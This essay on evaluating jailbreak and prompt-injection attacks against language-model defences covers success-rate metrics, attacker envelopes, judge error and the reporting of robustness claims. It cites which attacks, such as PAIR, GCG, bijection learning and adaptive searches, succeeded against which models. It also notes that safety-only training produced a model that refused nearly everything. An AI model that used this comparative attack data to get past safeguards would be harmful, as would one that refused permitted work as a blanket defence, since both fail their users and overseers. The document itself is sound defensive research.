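The averages had to match because the total area under the attainment function equals the average area from the individual runs, as López-Ibáñez, Vermetten and colleagues (2024) prove in *Using the Empirical Attainment Function for Analyzing Single-objective Black-box Optimization Algorithms*. The average therefore gives the total area but doesn't show how the individual runs contributed to it. That may matter a great deal to a defender, because an attacker who runs the search three times has an 87.5% chance of finding the erratic attack's perfect setting.

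The function also gives a median front, made up of the best combinations that at least half the runs reach, though no single run has to reach all of them. Subtracting one method's function from another's shows where each is more reliable. In one of López-Ibáñez and colleagues' comparisons, one optimisation algorithm was ahead between 50 and about 3,200 evaluations, and the other after that. A single average would not show this change.

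The drawback is that many runs are needed. With ten runs, a value of 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Each run should also repeat the whole search, since rerunning only the final prompts would miss most of the variation.

### Variant Sensitivity Measure and Union Coverage

The May 2026 position paper by Maple and colleagues, which reported the 36 settings against Mistral-7B, proposes two numbers to publish beside the best success rate. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) is

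(best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR.

It is 0 if all settings work equally well and close to 1 if the best setting does far better than the average. Union Coverage is the share of requests on which at least one tested setting succeeded.

The researchers tested two attacks on 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard list. They ran PAIR at nine settings, using three templates with one to three rounds of revision each. They ran bijection learning, which teaches the target a code and sends the request in that code, at 36 settings.

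| Attack and target | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

For PAIR, Union Coverage counts the three templates at three rounds each.

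Maple and colleagues agree that the best rate should be reported, because it describes what an attacker can do, but they argue that a defender who fixes only the requests exposed by the best setting will miss others. The results for Llama 3.1 8B support this, since the best setting found 17 vulnerable requests and all 36 settings together found 43.

VSM is harder to interpret because it depends on which settings the researchers include. On Mistral-7B, six of the 36 bijection settings succeeded on 49% to 81% of requests, and none of the other 30 exceeded 28%. Computed from the top six alone, VSM would be 0.19 instead of 0.80. An attacker who knows which settings work can ignore the rest. For the 20 identical settings that truly succeed half the time, chance alone would raise VSM from its true value of 0 to about 0.16.

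Each extra setting is also another try, so high Union Coverage doesn't show that settings have different strengths. PAIR's three templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests against Mistral-7B after three rounds. If their successes were independent, at least one would succeed on 93% of requests, more than the 88% observed. To find out whether varying the template helps, the researchers would need to compare the three templates' combined coverage with that of three runs of the best template.

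The six strong bijection settings don't disguise the request, because by the paper's definition their code leaves all 26 letters unchanged. Together they succeeded on 95 of the 100 requests. Much of the attack's apparent coverage may therefore reflect how readily Mistral-7B answers undisguised requests when someone asks several times.

### Baselines with the same number of attempts

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using 50 requests and three ways of judging success. Attacks that translate requests into less common languages ranked first, at 96.0%, when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success. They ranked last, at 2.7%, under a stricter model judge.

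The number of attempts also changed the ranking. On Vicuna, an attack that rephrases requests beat DeepInception, a fictional-scenario template, 64% to 32% under the strict judge. But the rephrasing attack could draw up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception only one. When the researchers allowed each at most five, DeepInception led 66% to 16%. They also cut the rephrasing attack from five searches to one, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal.

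Nguyen and colleagues make no claims of statistical significance, partly because they didn't repeat the complete experiment. If we treat the results as independent, the first lead is about 3.4 standard errors and the second about 5.9, so the choice of requests is unlikely to explain the reversal. Many smaller gaps in the study are much less certain. On Llama 2, for example, DeepInception beat a persuasion-based attack by 30% to 22%, a gap of less than one standard error. With 50 requests, two attacks with success rates near 50% must differ by about 20 points to be significant at the usual 5% level.

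The researchers then sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times, unchanged, at a common default level of randomness. The strict judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests, and one of the researchers, reading the responses informally, estimated about 42%. With one try per request, the same judge had found no successes. No attack in the main test had exceeded 30% on that model, though none drew more than 25 responses per request.

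Chouldechova and colleagues found something similar with another list of requests. They sent each request unaltered to Llama 2 7B 50 times, with the randomness turned up, and got a success rate of 83%. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study reached 88% on that model, with about 50 tries and a slightly different judge, and most stayed below 60%.

A team can't work out such a baseline from the success rate on one try. If that rate is 20%, the rate over 49 tries is still 20% when a fifth of requests always succeed and the rest never do, but almost 100% when every request has a 20% chance on each try. Chouldechova and colleagues found that turning up the randomness left the one-try rate near 20%, except at the highest levels, but spread the chance of success over more requests, so the rate over 49 tries rose.

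Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend testing unaltered requests on the same model with the same generation settings, both with a single attempt and with as many attempts as the attack gets. An attack that draws 25 responses per request should have to beat 25 plain repetitions. The team should keep the result for each request, because two methods with the same success rate may differ in how many requests they succeed on where plain repetition fails. The team can also use these results to run a paired bootstrap on the attack's lead over the baseline.

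## Can these scores show that one defence is better than another?

The four results for Methods A and B can also describe two defences. Suppose a developer is choosing between Defence X and Defence Y. Attackers get Method A's results against Defence X (30% success for $10 or 90% for $80) and Method B's results against Defence Y (50% for $35 or 70% for $40). For the developer, a lower hypervolume is better.

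| Attacker's budget per request | Success against X | Success against Y | Safer defence |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| $20 | 30% | 0% | Y |
| $50 | 30% | 70% | X |
| $100 | 90% | 70% | Y |

Whether X or Y is the safer defence depends on the attacker's budget, and a single score for each defence can't show this because it can only rank one above the other. Hypervolume with a $100 limit ranks X as safer, even though an attacker with exactly $100 succeeds more often against X. With a limit of $50 or $400, it would rank Y as safer.

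To choose, the developer has to estimate how much harm is at stake at each budget. Let h₂₀, h₅₀ and h₁₀₀ be the harm that attackers with $20, $50 and $100 would do if all their requests succeeded. X leads to less expected harm only if

4h₅₀ > 3h₂₀ + 2h₁₀₀.

If the three groups could do equal harm, Y would be the better choice. The developer can skip this estimate only if one defence is at least as safe as the other at every budget.

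### The attacker envelope

A real red team tries several attack methods against each defence, and an attacker can pick whichever works best. The right front for a defence is therefore its attacker envelope, the front formed by pooling the results of every attack method tried against it.

Many evaluations average over the attacks instead. Suppose three attacks cost the same and succeed on 5%, 5% and 80% of requests against an uneven defence, and on 35% each against an even one. The averages are 30% and 35%, so the uneven defence looks slightly safer. But an attacker who knows which attack works best succeeds on 80% of requests against the uneven defence and 35% against the even one. The average would be appropriate if attackers picked a method at random, but news of a working jailbreak tends to spread, so attackers can often find out which method to use.

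An attacker can also try all three attacks on the same request. If the attacks succeed independently, at least one works on about 82% of requests against the uneven defence and 73% against the even one. If their successes overlap as little as possible, the figures are 90% and 100%, which makes the even defence the weaker one. The red team should therefore add sequences of attacks to the pool as extra settings, at their combined cost. This requires the result of each attack on each request.

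Real models also rank differently by average than by worst case. *SoK* (2026), a survey and benchmark of jailbreaks, tested 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. The table covers the four models with the lowest averages.

| Model | Average ASR | Highest ASR | Most successful attack |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| o1-mini | 16.8% | 68.5% | ReNeLLM |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.2% | 79.5% | ReNeLLM |
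| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.6% | 64.0% | GPTFuzzer |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 35.1% | 73.0% | ActorBreaker |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the second-lowest average of the four models but the highest worst case, 15.5 points from Gemini 2.0 Flash's. The results vary in half-point steps, which suggests that each rate came from 200 requests. If so, that gap is about 3.5 standard errors, while the 4.5-point gap between Gemini and o1-mini is only about one.

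*SoK* also reports the average number of tokens each attack used against Llama 3 8B. Combining these averages with the success rates on that model gives a rough estimate of the highest success rate an attacker can reach with a given number of tokens.

| Attack on the envelope | Average tokens | ASR |
|---|---:|---:|
| CodeAttacker | 889 | 57.5% |
| ReNeLLM | 5,682 | 66.0% |
| ActorBreaker | 81,789 | 68.0% |
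| LLM-Adaptive | 444,005 | 97.0% |

CodeAttacker dominates the other nine attacks because it uses fewer tokens and succeeds more often than any of them. The model's average ASR over all 13 attacks is 41.6%, but an attacker limited to 1,000 tokens can reach 57.5%. Testing ten more weak attacks would lower the average without changing the envelope. A red team has to measure the envelope separately for each model, because the most successful attack on one can fail on another. LLM-Adaptive succeeded on 97% of requests against Llama 3 8B but on none against o1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen2.5-Max.

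### Why a measured envelope is only a minimum

A measured envelope gives only a lower bound on what attackers can achieve, because someone may still find a better attack. Suppose the red team never found the $80 setting against Defence X. At $100, it would report attack success rates of 30% against X and 70% against Y, when the true rates are 90% and 70%. X would look safer at every budget from $35 up only because the team missed that setting. To be sure that X is safer at $100, the developer would need an upper bound on attack success against X, which red-teaming can't provide.

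These minimums can be far below the true values. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-examined 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Researchers usually test such defences with fixed lists of known attacks, or with automated attacks that use little computation and take no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which adjust to the particular defence, with ample computation. Success rates exceeded 90% against most of the 12.

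More effort and different attackers can raise the minimum further. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants. On a selected subset of tests, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. They conclude that an evaluation can fail to break a defence but can never prove it robust. They also warn that their numbers don't rank the 12 defences, partly because they followed each defence's own test procedure.

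The study wasn't designed to measure how hard each defence was to break, so it doesn't show that the broken ones were useless. A defence that every determined attacker can beat may still make attacks slower or more expensive. But estimates of that expense, like success rates, depend on how good the red team's attack is. A team that uses a poor attack will overestimate what a good one costs.

#### Making the search effort equal

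Running the same strong attack against every defence would make comparisons fairer. Limbach and colleagues write that a standard attack, AutoAttack, has largely solved this problem for image classifiers. They say language models have no equivalent yet, and propose their own attack as a step towards one. Even a standard attack may suit one defence better than another, though, so equal effort doesn't guarantee that the two measured minimums are equally close to the true ones.

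Equal effort is harder to arrange with human red-teamers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared several versions of Anthropic's filters against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some versions had received much more red-teaming than others, so the researchers divided the number of serious vulnerabilities by the number of queries. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older design and one in 198,000 against the newest, or 18.7 and 5.1 per million queries.

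That is a large difference in rates, but it is based on few events. If the two systems had the same true rate, the newest would still account for at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. The calculation also treats every query as equally likely to find something, whereas a red-teamer may need thousands of failed queries to develop one good attack. The two systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the older design and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the newest.

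The results for an intermediate version depended heavily on who was searching for attacks. In 569,000 queries, nobody in the paid red-teaming programme found a single attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the programme later found such attacks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

#### Judges that favour one defence

Equal effort still isn't enough if the judge makes different mistakes about different defences. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the measured success rate. If an attack truly succeeds on a share α of requests, and the judge correctly recognises a share t of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the expected measured rate is

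tα + f(1 − α).

In the paper's example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But the measured success rate is 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because the judge's mistakes on the second are more often false alarms. This can happen when a defence changes how a model refuses. The paper cites an earlier study in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful response, but rarely made that mistake with other models. A red team that compares defences should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions for each defence separately.

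### Risk-compute curves

In the June 2026 paper that proposed measuring attacks in FLOPs, Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared how much computation it takes to attack different models. They tested ten models with up to three attacks each: Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), PAIR, and JailBroken, which picks at random from eight fixed strategies. Each attack could take up to ten steps per request and stopped at its first success. They used 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from a similar list, JailbreakBench, and ran each test with ten random seeds.

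They summarise each test with a risk-compute curve, which plots R(λ) against C(λ) as the step limit λ rises to ten. R(λ) is the risk, the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within λ steps. C(λ) is the average computation per request within that limit, counting only the steps up to the first success.

*Compute to 50% risk* is the lowest C(λ) at which R(λ) reaches 50%. It is infinite if R(λ) never reaches 50%. C(λ) is an average, so it isn't an attack budget in the sense used for Defences X and Y. Some requests may succeed after one step, while others use every step allowed.

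#### Qwen3-4B and its safety-trained version

Comparing Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with extra safety training, comes closest to a choice between two defences. The table shows their HarmBench results, with ASR after ten steps and computation in TFLOPs (trillions of operations).

| Attack | ASR, original | ASR, SafeRL | Compute to 50%, original | Compute to 50%, SafeRL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
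| GCG | 0.36 | 0.67 | Never reached | 189.0 |
| PAIR | 0.98 | 0.75 | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| JailBroken | 0.86 | 0.83 | 21.2 | 24.5 |

Safety training made the model harder to attack with PAIR and slightly harder with JailBroken, but much easier with GCG. A developer who tested only one of these attacks could have concluded that the training helped or that it hurt, depending on the attack. The results on JailbreakBench were similar, with the attack success rate rising from 0.28 to 0.63 under GCG and falling from 0.96 to 0.74 under PAIR. JailbreakBench shares some requests with the first list, so the two sets of results are only partly independent.

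Averaging the three success rates would suggest that safety training achieved almost nothing, since the average is 0.73 before and 0.75 after. Pooling the attacks instead gives SafeRL a modest advantage. The highest success rate falls from 98%, with PAIR, to 83%, with JailBroken. JailBroken reaches 50% with the least computation against both models, and it needs about 16% more against SafeRL. GCG's improvement matters little to an attacker who can use JailBroken, which reaches 50% against SafeRL with about an eighth of the computation. It still matters to the developer, because a more efficient attack might exploit the weakness it reveals.

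The ranking of two defences can also change with the attack budget. Under PAIR, the original model was safer at low compute budgets and SafeRL was safer at higher ones. Comparing ASR only after ten steps would miss this reversal, just as comparing X and Y only at $100 would miss the budgets at which X is safer.

Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the GCG result to the safety training, which used adversarial prompts in natural language, whereas GCG produces odd strings of tokens. That could explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but not why the trained model did worse than the original.

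#### Training stages, model size and types of harm

Sometimes one model scores better than another under every attack tested. Tulu 3 is a family of models whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The version trained only on example answers had ASRs of 0.31, 0.42 and 0.50 under GCG, PAIR and JailBroken respectively. After two further stages of training, the ASRs were 0.54, 0.79 and 0.90, and attacks reached 50% success with less computation. On this evidence, the earlier version is safer against all three attacks.

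Models of different sizes are harder to compare. With GCG, reaching 50% took 20 times as much computation for the largest Qwen2.5 model tested as for the smallest. The largest model is about 15 times as big, and each GCG step on it takes roughly 15 times as much computation, so most of the increase comes from running a larger model and only a little from needing more steps. With JailBroken, the computation needed rose only 2.8-fold. If a provider runs the model, the attacker pays for the extra computation only through the provider's prices.

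An average over requests, like an average over attacks, can hide a weak point. With JailBroken on HarmBench, the computation needed to reach 50% against SafeRL varied about fivefold between categories of harm, with cybercrime needing the least and harassment the most. The model's resistance to harassment requests doesn't hinder an attacker interested only in cybercrime, so a developer worried about that attacker needs a separate curve for cybercrime.

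All of these costs may be too high, because the researchers didn't use attacks that adapt to the defence. They acknowledge that such attacks would probably tighten their estimates.

#### Problems with average efficiency

Ehghaghi and colleagues also report average efficiency, which they describe as the risk an attacker gains per FLOP. They define it as the area under the risk-compute curve divided by the highest average computation on that curve. The area is in units of risk times TFLOPs, so dividing it by TFLOPs gives the curve's average height, a number with no units.

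The paper's tables, however, give average efficiency in thousandths of risk per TFLOP, and the value for PAIR against the original Qwen3-4B is 16.6. If that were the curve's average height, the average risk would be 1.7%, far too low for a curve that passes 50% at 31.3 TFLOPs and ends at 98%. The tabulated values probably come from a different formula that divides by computation once more.

Using the printed formula would cause another problem, because it scales each curve by its own maximum cost. In the running example, X's front averages 26.3% over budgets up to $80, and Y's averages 6.3% over budgets up to $40. Y looks far safer only because its average leaves out budgets above $40, which include nearly all those at which attackers succeed. When both are averaged from $0 to $100, X scores 39.0% and Y scores 44.5%, so X looks safer. A fair comparison needs the same cost limit for both defences,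 which makes the average height a hypervolume with a stated reference point.

The computation totals don't quite fit the paper's description either. They include the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model whose input averages roughly 2,000 tokens, according to the paper. By the paper's formula, one call to the judge would take about 32 TFLOPs, yet the reported compute to 50% risk is as low as 8.2 TFLOPs. If the judge accounts for much of the total, it also makes targets look more alike, because judging takes about the same compute for every target.

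None of this changes which model does better in the Qwen3-4B comparison. For each attack, the ASR, the compute to 50% risk and the tabulated average efficiency all favour the same model. But the size of a difference in average efficiency is hard to interpret until it is clear how average efficiency was calculated.

### What a defence costs its owner

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on any measure of attack success, because no attack succeeds. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar result from the development of Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, where training that rewarded only safety produced near-perfect safety through an extremely high refusal rate. After a penalty for excessive refusals was added, the model's safety score on a separate safety classifier rose from about 60 to over 97, without the loss of quality seen in safety-only training.

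Defences can also slow a service down, make it more expensive to run or reduce the quality of its answers. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals of harmless requests, lost accuracy and token use for 11 defences on six open models. Self-Defend, which has the model examine a request before answering, let through the fewest harmful requests on five of the six. On Mistral 7B it let through 1%, compared with 28% for the undefended model. But on Gemma 2 9B it refused more than half of a set of harmless requests that contained sensitive words. A perplexity filter had little effect on accuracy but refused many ordinary requests. SmoothLLM, which runs several rounds of processing, was the most expensive to run.

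The harmful requests in that study didn't use jailbreaks, so its safety results show how the defences handle undisguised misuse. They can't replace an attacker envelope.

*Capability-Routed Guard* (2026) points out that measuring delay during an attack can make a weak defence look fast, because attacks stop when they succeed. The paper therefore times only the harmful requests that each defence blocked. This removes the weak defence's advantage, but the comparison may still be uneven because each defence blocks a different set of requests, and some may take longer to process than others. Most users send harmless requests, so their delay needs to be measured separately on ordinary traffic.

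Some papers now plot safety against refusals. *TERM* (2026), a November paper, compares a new defence with seven others on three models. On all three, the new defence blocked the most attacks on average and refused the fewest harmless requests, so it dominates the others on those two measures. But the averages cover several attacks, and a defence can have the best average even if one attack succeeds against it most of the time. The plot would be more useful to a defender if it showed the highest success rate at a stated budget instead of the average.

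#### Two decisions, two sets of objectives

A defence's drawbacks, such as the rate at which it refuses harmless requests, shouldn't be extra axes on the attacker's front. An attacker choosing a setting cares about success, price and perhaps detection, but not about that refusal rate. The rate is also the same for every attack setting tested against a given defence, so it can't be part of a trade-off between settings.

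Hypervolume gives absurd results if the team adds refusals of harmless requests as another bad outcome, measured from zero. The extra axis multiplies each defence's hypervolume by its refusal rate, so an undefended model that refuses nothing scores zero, the best possible score, however easily attackers succeed. A model that refuses everything also scores zero, because attackers never succeed.

A defender can avoid this by choosing in two steps. Because the attacker acts after the defence is chosen, the red team first finds the attacker envelope for each defence and reads off the success rate at the budgets that matter. The defender then compares the defences on those rates and on refusals, delay and expense, where lower is better on every measure. Cunningham and colleagues' results for four systems illustrate this comparison.

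| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Older design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads whole exchanges | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage filter | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Newest system | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The newest system dominates the older design, and the two-stage filter dominates the single filter, although the two filters have almost identical vulnerability rates. That leaves the two-stage filter and the newest system. The newest system is cheaper and has the lowest measured vulnerability rate, but it refuses about 500 requests per million, compared with 360 for the two-stage filter. Some of those refusals may be correct, since real traffic includes harmful requests.

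Refusal rates from different tests can be as hard to compare as attack success rates. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the older design, reported that it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues contrast that figure with their newest system's refusal rate of 0.05%. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the apparent improvement can't be due to the newest system's design.

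Most filters also have an adjustable threshold, and a stricter threshold blocks more attacks and more harmless requests. Comparing two filters at one threshold each therefore has the same problem as comparing two attack methods at one setting each. If Defence X refuses 1% of harmless requests and Defence Y refuses 5%, the developer should test how well attackers do against X when it also refuses 5%. Cunningham and colleagues similarly adjusted the thresholds of the older design and the single filter before red-teaming them, so that each refused 0.1% of a public collection of real conversations.

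## What should a published robustness claim report?

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) measures attackers' effort in attempts, model calls, requests or expert hours, depending on the test.

One test covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. The security company Gray Swan ran 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios. The card gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a set number of attempts.

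| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

For two of the models, the risk from 15 attempts is more than ten times the risk from one, and for the third it is about ten times, so a single-attempt rate would be of little use to a defender facing persistent attackers. The most robust model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts. That comparison is less exact because other companies' public services may include extra safeguards.

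A second test used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The card also gives results for a stronger version of Shade, trained longer on more varied attacks. The table shows the results without the extra filters that look for injected instructions.

| Model | Older Shade: attempts that succeeded | Older Shade: scenarios breached | Stronger Shade: attempts that succeeded | Stronger Shade: scenarios breached |
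|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 looks safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but less safe against the stronger one. The ranking can also depend on whether successes are counted by attempt or by scenario. With the extra filters on, the stronger attacker succeeded on 12.80% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 15.76% against Sonnet 5, but breached 36 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and 35 against Sonnet 5. A difference of one scenario could easily be chance.

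Human testers' results depend on what counts as a break. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce known exploits, and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic's review found that one was permitted work and six produced no working exploit. The other four produced one, but only with help from a second, weaker model. The count is therefore 11 for all candidates, four for working exploits and zero for working exploits that Fable 5.1 produced alone.

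The card notes that repeated attempts increase a real attacker's chance of detection. But its sections on cyber safeguards and prompt injection don't give the detection rate or monetary cost of these attacks. They report how many harmful examples the classifiers flag, but those examples come from a separate set. Readers can't use that figure to estimate how often the attacks would be detected, because attackers look for prompts that the classifiers miss. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker has 400 calls to the protected model and learns whenever a filter blocks it. Anthropic could count those blocks and publish a detection rate with little extra work.

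OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusal is one layer of OpenAI's safeguards, alongside classifiers and offline detection. The refusal rate also doesn't determine the risk from repeated attempts. If each request is tried ten times independently, the average chance of avoiding refusal at least once could be anywhere from 8.5% to 59%, depending on how evenly the 8.5% average chance per try is spread across requests.

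For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026), the AI Security Institute disabled the cyber safeguards on the two OpenAI models and had them try to break into a simulated company network, so the results describe the models' capability, not the robustness of the public service. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and its quickest run used about $50 of computation. No security team was watching the network, so these figures cover success and cost but not stealth. Reporting them as "12 out of 12 for $50" would repeat the mistake of crediting Method A with 90% success for $10, because the $50 applies only to the quickest run.

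### REPRO's 100% success rate

In *REPRO* (October 2026), Alotaibi and Ahmed presented an attack method that uses a small language model to evolve prompts. They report a 100% attack success rate on all 36 target models, with a median of 24 queries to the target per request.

A median of 24 queries means that only about half of the searches had finished by then, so the success rate with a 24-query budget was about 50%. The median comes from 211 requests on five of the 36 models. The paper compares it with "up to 10,000" queries for an earlier attack, which is a maximum rather than a median.

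Alotaibi and Ahmed disclose a more serious limitation in their abstract. The judge that guided the search also produced the reported success rate, and each search stopped as soon as that judge accepted a response, so every extra query added another chance of a false positive. If a judge wrongly accepted 3% of harmless responses, with independent errors, half of all searches against a model that never gave a harmful answer would be counted as successes within 23 queries, and nearly all would be eventually. REPRO's judge may be more accurate than this, but the two headline figures can't rule out such an error rate. Scoring the saved responses with a second judge could settle the question.

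*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used separate judging of this kind. Its automated attacks made hundreds of thousands of attempts across 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three judge models re-examined every apparent success and decided by majority vote. Most of the successes it upheld came from attacks that adapt to the model's responses, while fixed ways of disguising requests almost never worked. An average over all attacks would have hidden this difference.

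REPRO is designed for four objectives, which are success, transfer between deployment environments, low detectability and short prompts, but the experiments used only success. Alotaibi and Ahmed state that they report no Pareto front, hypervolume, detectability or length results, and that readers should treat the four-objective version as a formulation, not an evaluated capability. Yet the paper's comparison table lists all four objectives beside REPRO's 100% and "ASR only" beside every rival. Someone who reads only the table would miss the caveat, so it should appear there too.

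Even a full evaluation would have left stealth uncertain, because REPRO's detectability measure counts words from a list of suspicious markers, and that count may not predict what a provider's filters would flag.

### A reporting record

A robustness claim needs a short record that lets readers check it and apply it to the attackers they care about. The record should start with the threat model: who the attacker is, what access they have and how much they can spend. It should also identify the exact system tested, including filters and any model that takes over when a filter intervenes. In Shade's coding tests without the extra filters, Fable 5.1's classifiers sent many requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through that model. Reporting those results as Fable 5.1's robustness without mentioning Opus 4.8 would lead a developer to the wrong fix.

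The record needs a date because developers replace models quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared ten weeks after the card for Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared about eleven weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra.

Readers also need the definition of success, the judge used and an estimate of the judge's error rate. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch, while Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak. A stated definition would make such a dispute easier to settle. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 50 responses to attacks in less common languages and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. If success is defined loosely, as any response without a refusal phrase, a judge could count these translations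 as successful attacks.

The full table of settings should include the failures. Maple and colleagues point out that this takes little extra work, because anyone who reports the best of several settings has already run the others. They cite an attack on Claude 2 that succeeded on 24% of requests when it used the programming language Python and on 74% when it used Go. A red team that tried only Python would have made the model look much safer, and readers would need a list of settings to see that other languages were untested. Reporting failed settings also saves other teams work and shows how widely the red team searched.

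The team can use that table to report the best success rate at several stated budgets and detection limits. He et al. do this for the number of calls to the target, writing ASR@20 for the success rate within 20 calls. The budgets should come from the threat model, and at least one should be higher than the defender expects attackers to have.

The report should give bootstrap confidence intervals for the Pareto front, and the team should choose settings on one list of requests and measure their results on another. If the team also reports an indicator, it should fix the reference point, scale and any reference set before it sees the results, so that it can't pick the version that favours its defence. It should also run a sensitivity check and report the range of plausible choices over which the ranking holds and the values at which it reverses.

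Finally, the record should state how much effort went into attacking each defence. The older version of Shade succeeded against Sonnet 5 in seven of 40 scenarios, and the stronger version succeeded in 36. If a team had tested Sonnet 5 only with the older version and a rival only with the stronger one, almost any rival would have looked worse.

### A specimen for Defences X and Y

In the running example, attackers get Method A's results against Defence X and Method B's against Defence Y. Suppose the red team also tried, on each defence, one attack setting that mostly failed. The team chose its settings using a separate list of requests, then tested each setting on 100 new ones.

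| Defence and setting | Cost per request | Success (95% interval) | Attempts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| X, cheap | $10 | 30% (21–39%) | 10% |
| X, expensive | $80 | 90% (84–96%) | 60% |
| X, mostly failed | $60 | 5% (1–9%) | 70% |
| Y, cheap | $35 | 50% (40–60%) | 50% |
| Y, expensive | $40 | 70% (61–79%) | 50% |
| Y, mostly failed | $90 | 10% (4–16%) | 80% |

The failed settings don't affect either front, because cheaper settings succeed more often and trigger fewer flags. The next table gives the best success rate that attackers with different limits can achieve.

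| Budget per request | Highest detection rate the attacker accepts | Success against X | Success against Y |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $20 | Any | 30% | No affordable setting |
| $50 | Any | 30% | 70% |
| $100 | Any | 90% | 70% |
| $100 | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| $100 | 20% | 30% | No setting quiet enough |

The rest of the record fits in a few lines.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Can send requests but can't see the model's weights; spends up to $100 per request |
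| System | Same model behind both defences, with version numbers and test dates |
| Judge | Same judge and cut-off for both; people checked a sample of decisions for each defence |
| Search effort | 40 hours and three settings per defence |
| Indicator, fixed in advance | Hypervolume of success and cost, in dollars, measured from $100 and 0% success |
| Result | X 39.0%, Y 44.5%; difference 5.5 points (95% interval −2.9 to 13.9) |
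| Sensitivity | X scores lower (safer) for cost limits from $56.25 to $127.50, and Y outside that range; Y also scores lower on a logarithmic cost scale |

The difference in hypervolume could be chance, but the differences at particular budgets are much clearer. At $50, the attack success rate is 40 percentage points lower against X than against Y (95% interval 27 to 53). At $100, it is 20 points higher (95% interval 9 to 31). Hypervolume averages over budgets where X is ahead and budgets where Y is ahead, so these differences partly cancel. A team that published only the hypervolume difference and its interval might conclude that the defences were about equally good, even though X is better against attackers with $50 to spend and Y is better against attackers with $100.

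"Defence X is more robust" is therefore too broad. The data support a claim like this:

> At $20 per request, we found a working attack against Defence X but none against Defence Y. At $50, the best attack we found succeeded on 30% of requests against X and 70% against Y. At $100, the best attack we found succeeded on 90% against X and 70% against Y. These rates are minimums, because we searched for 40 hours and may have missed better attacks.

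A one-sentence summary can still be accurate, for example "X did better than Y against attackers with $50 per request, but worse against attackers with $20 or $100."

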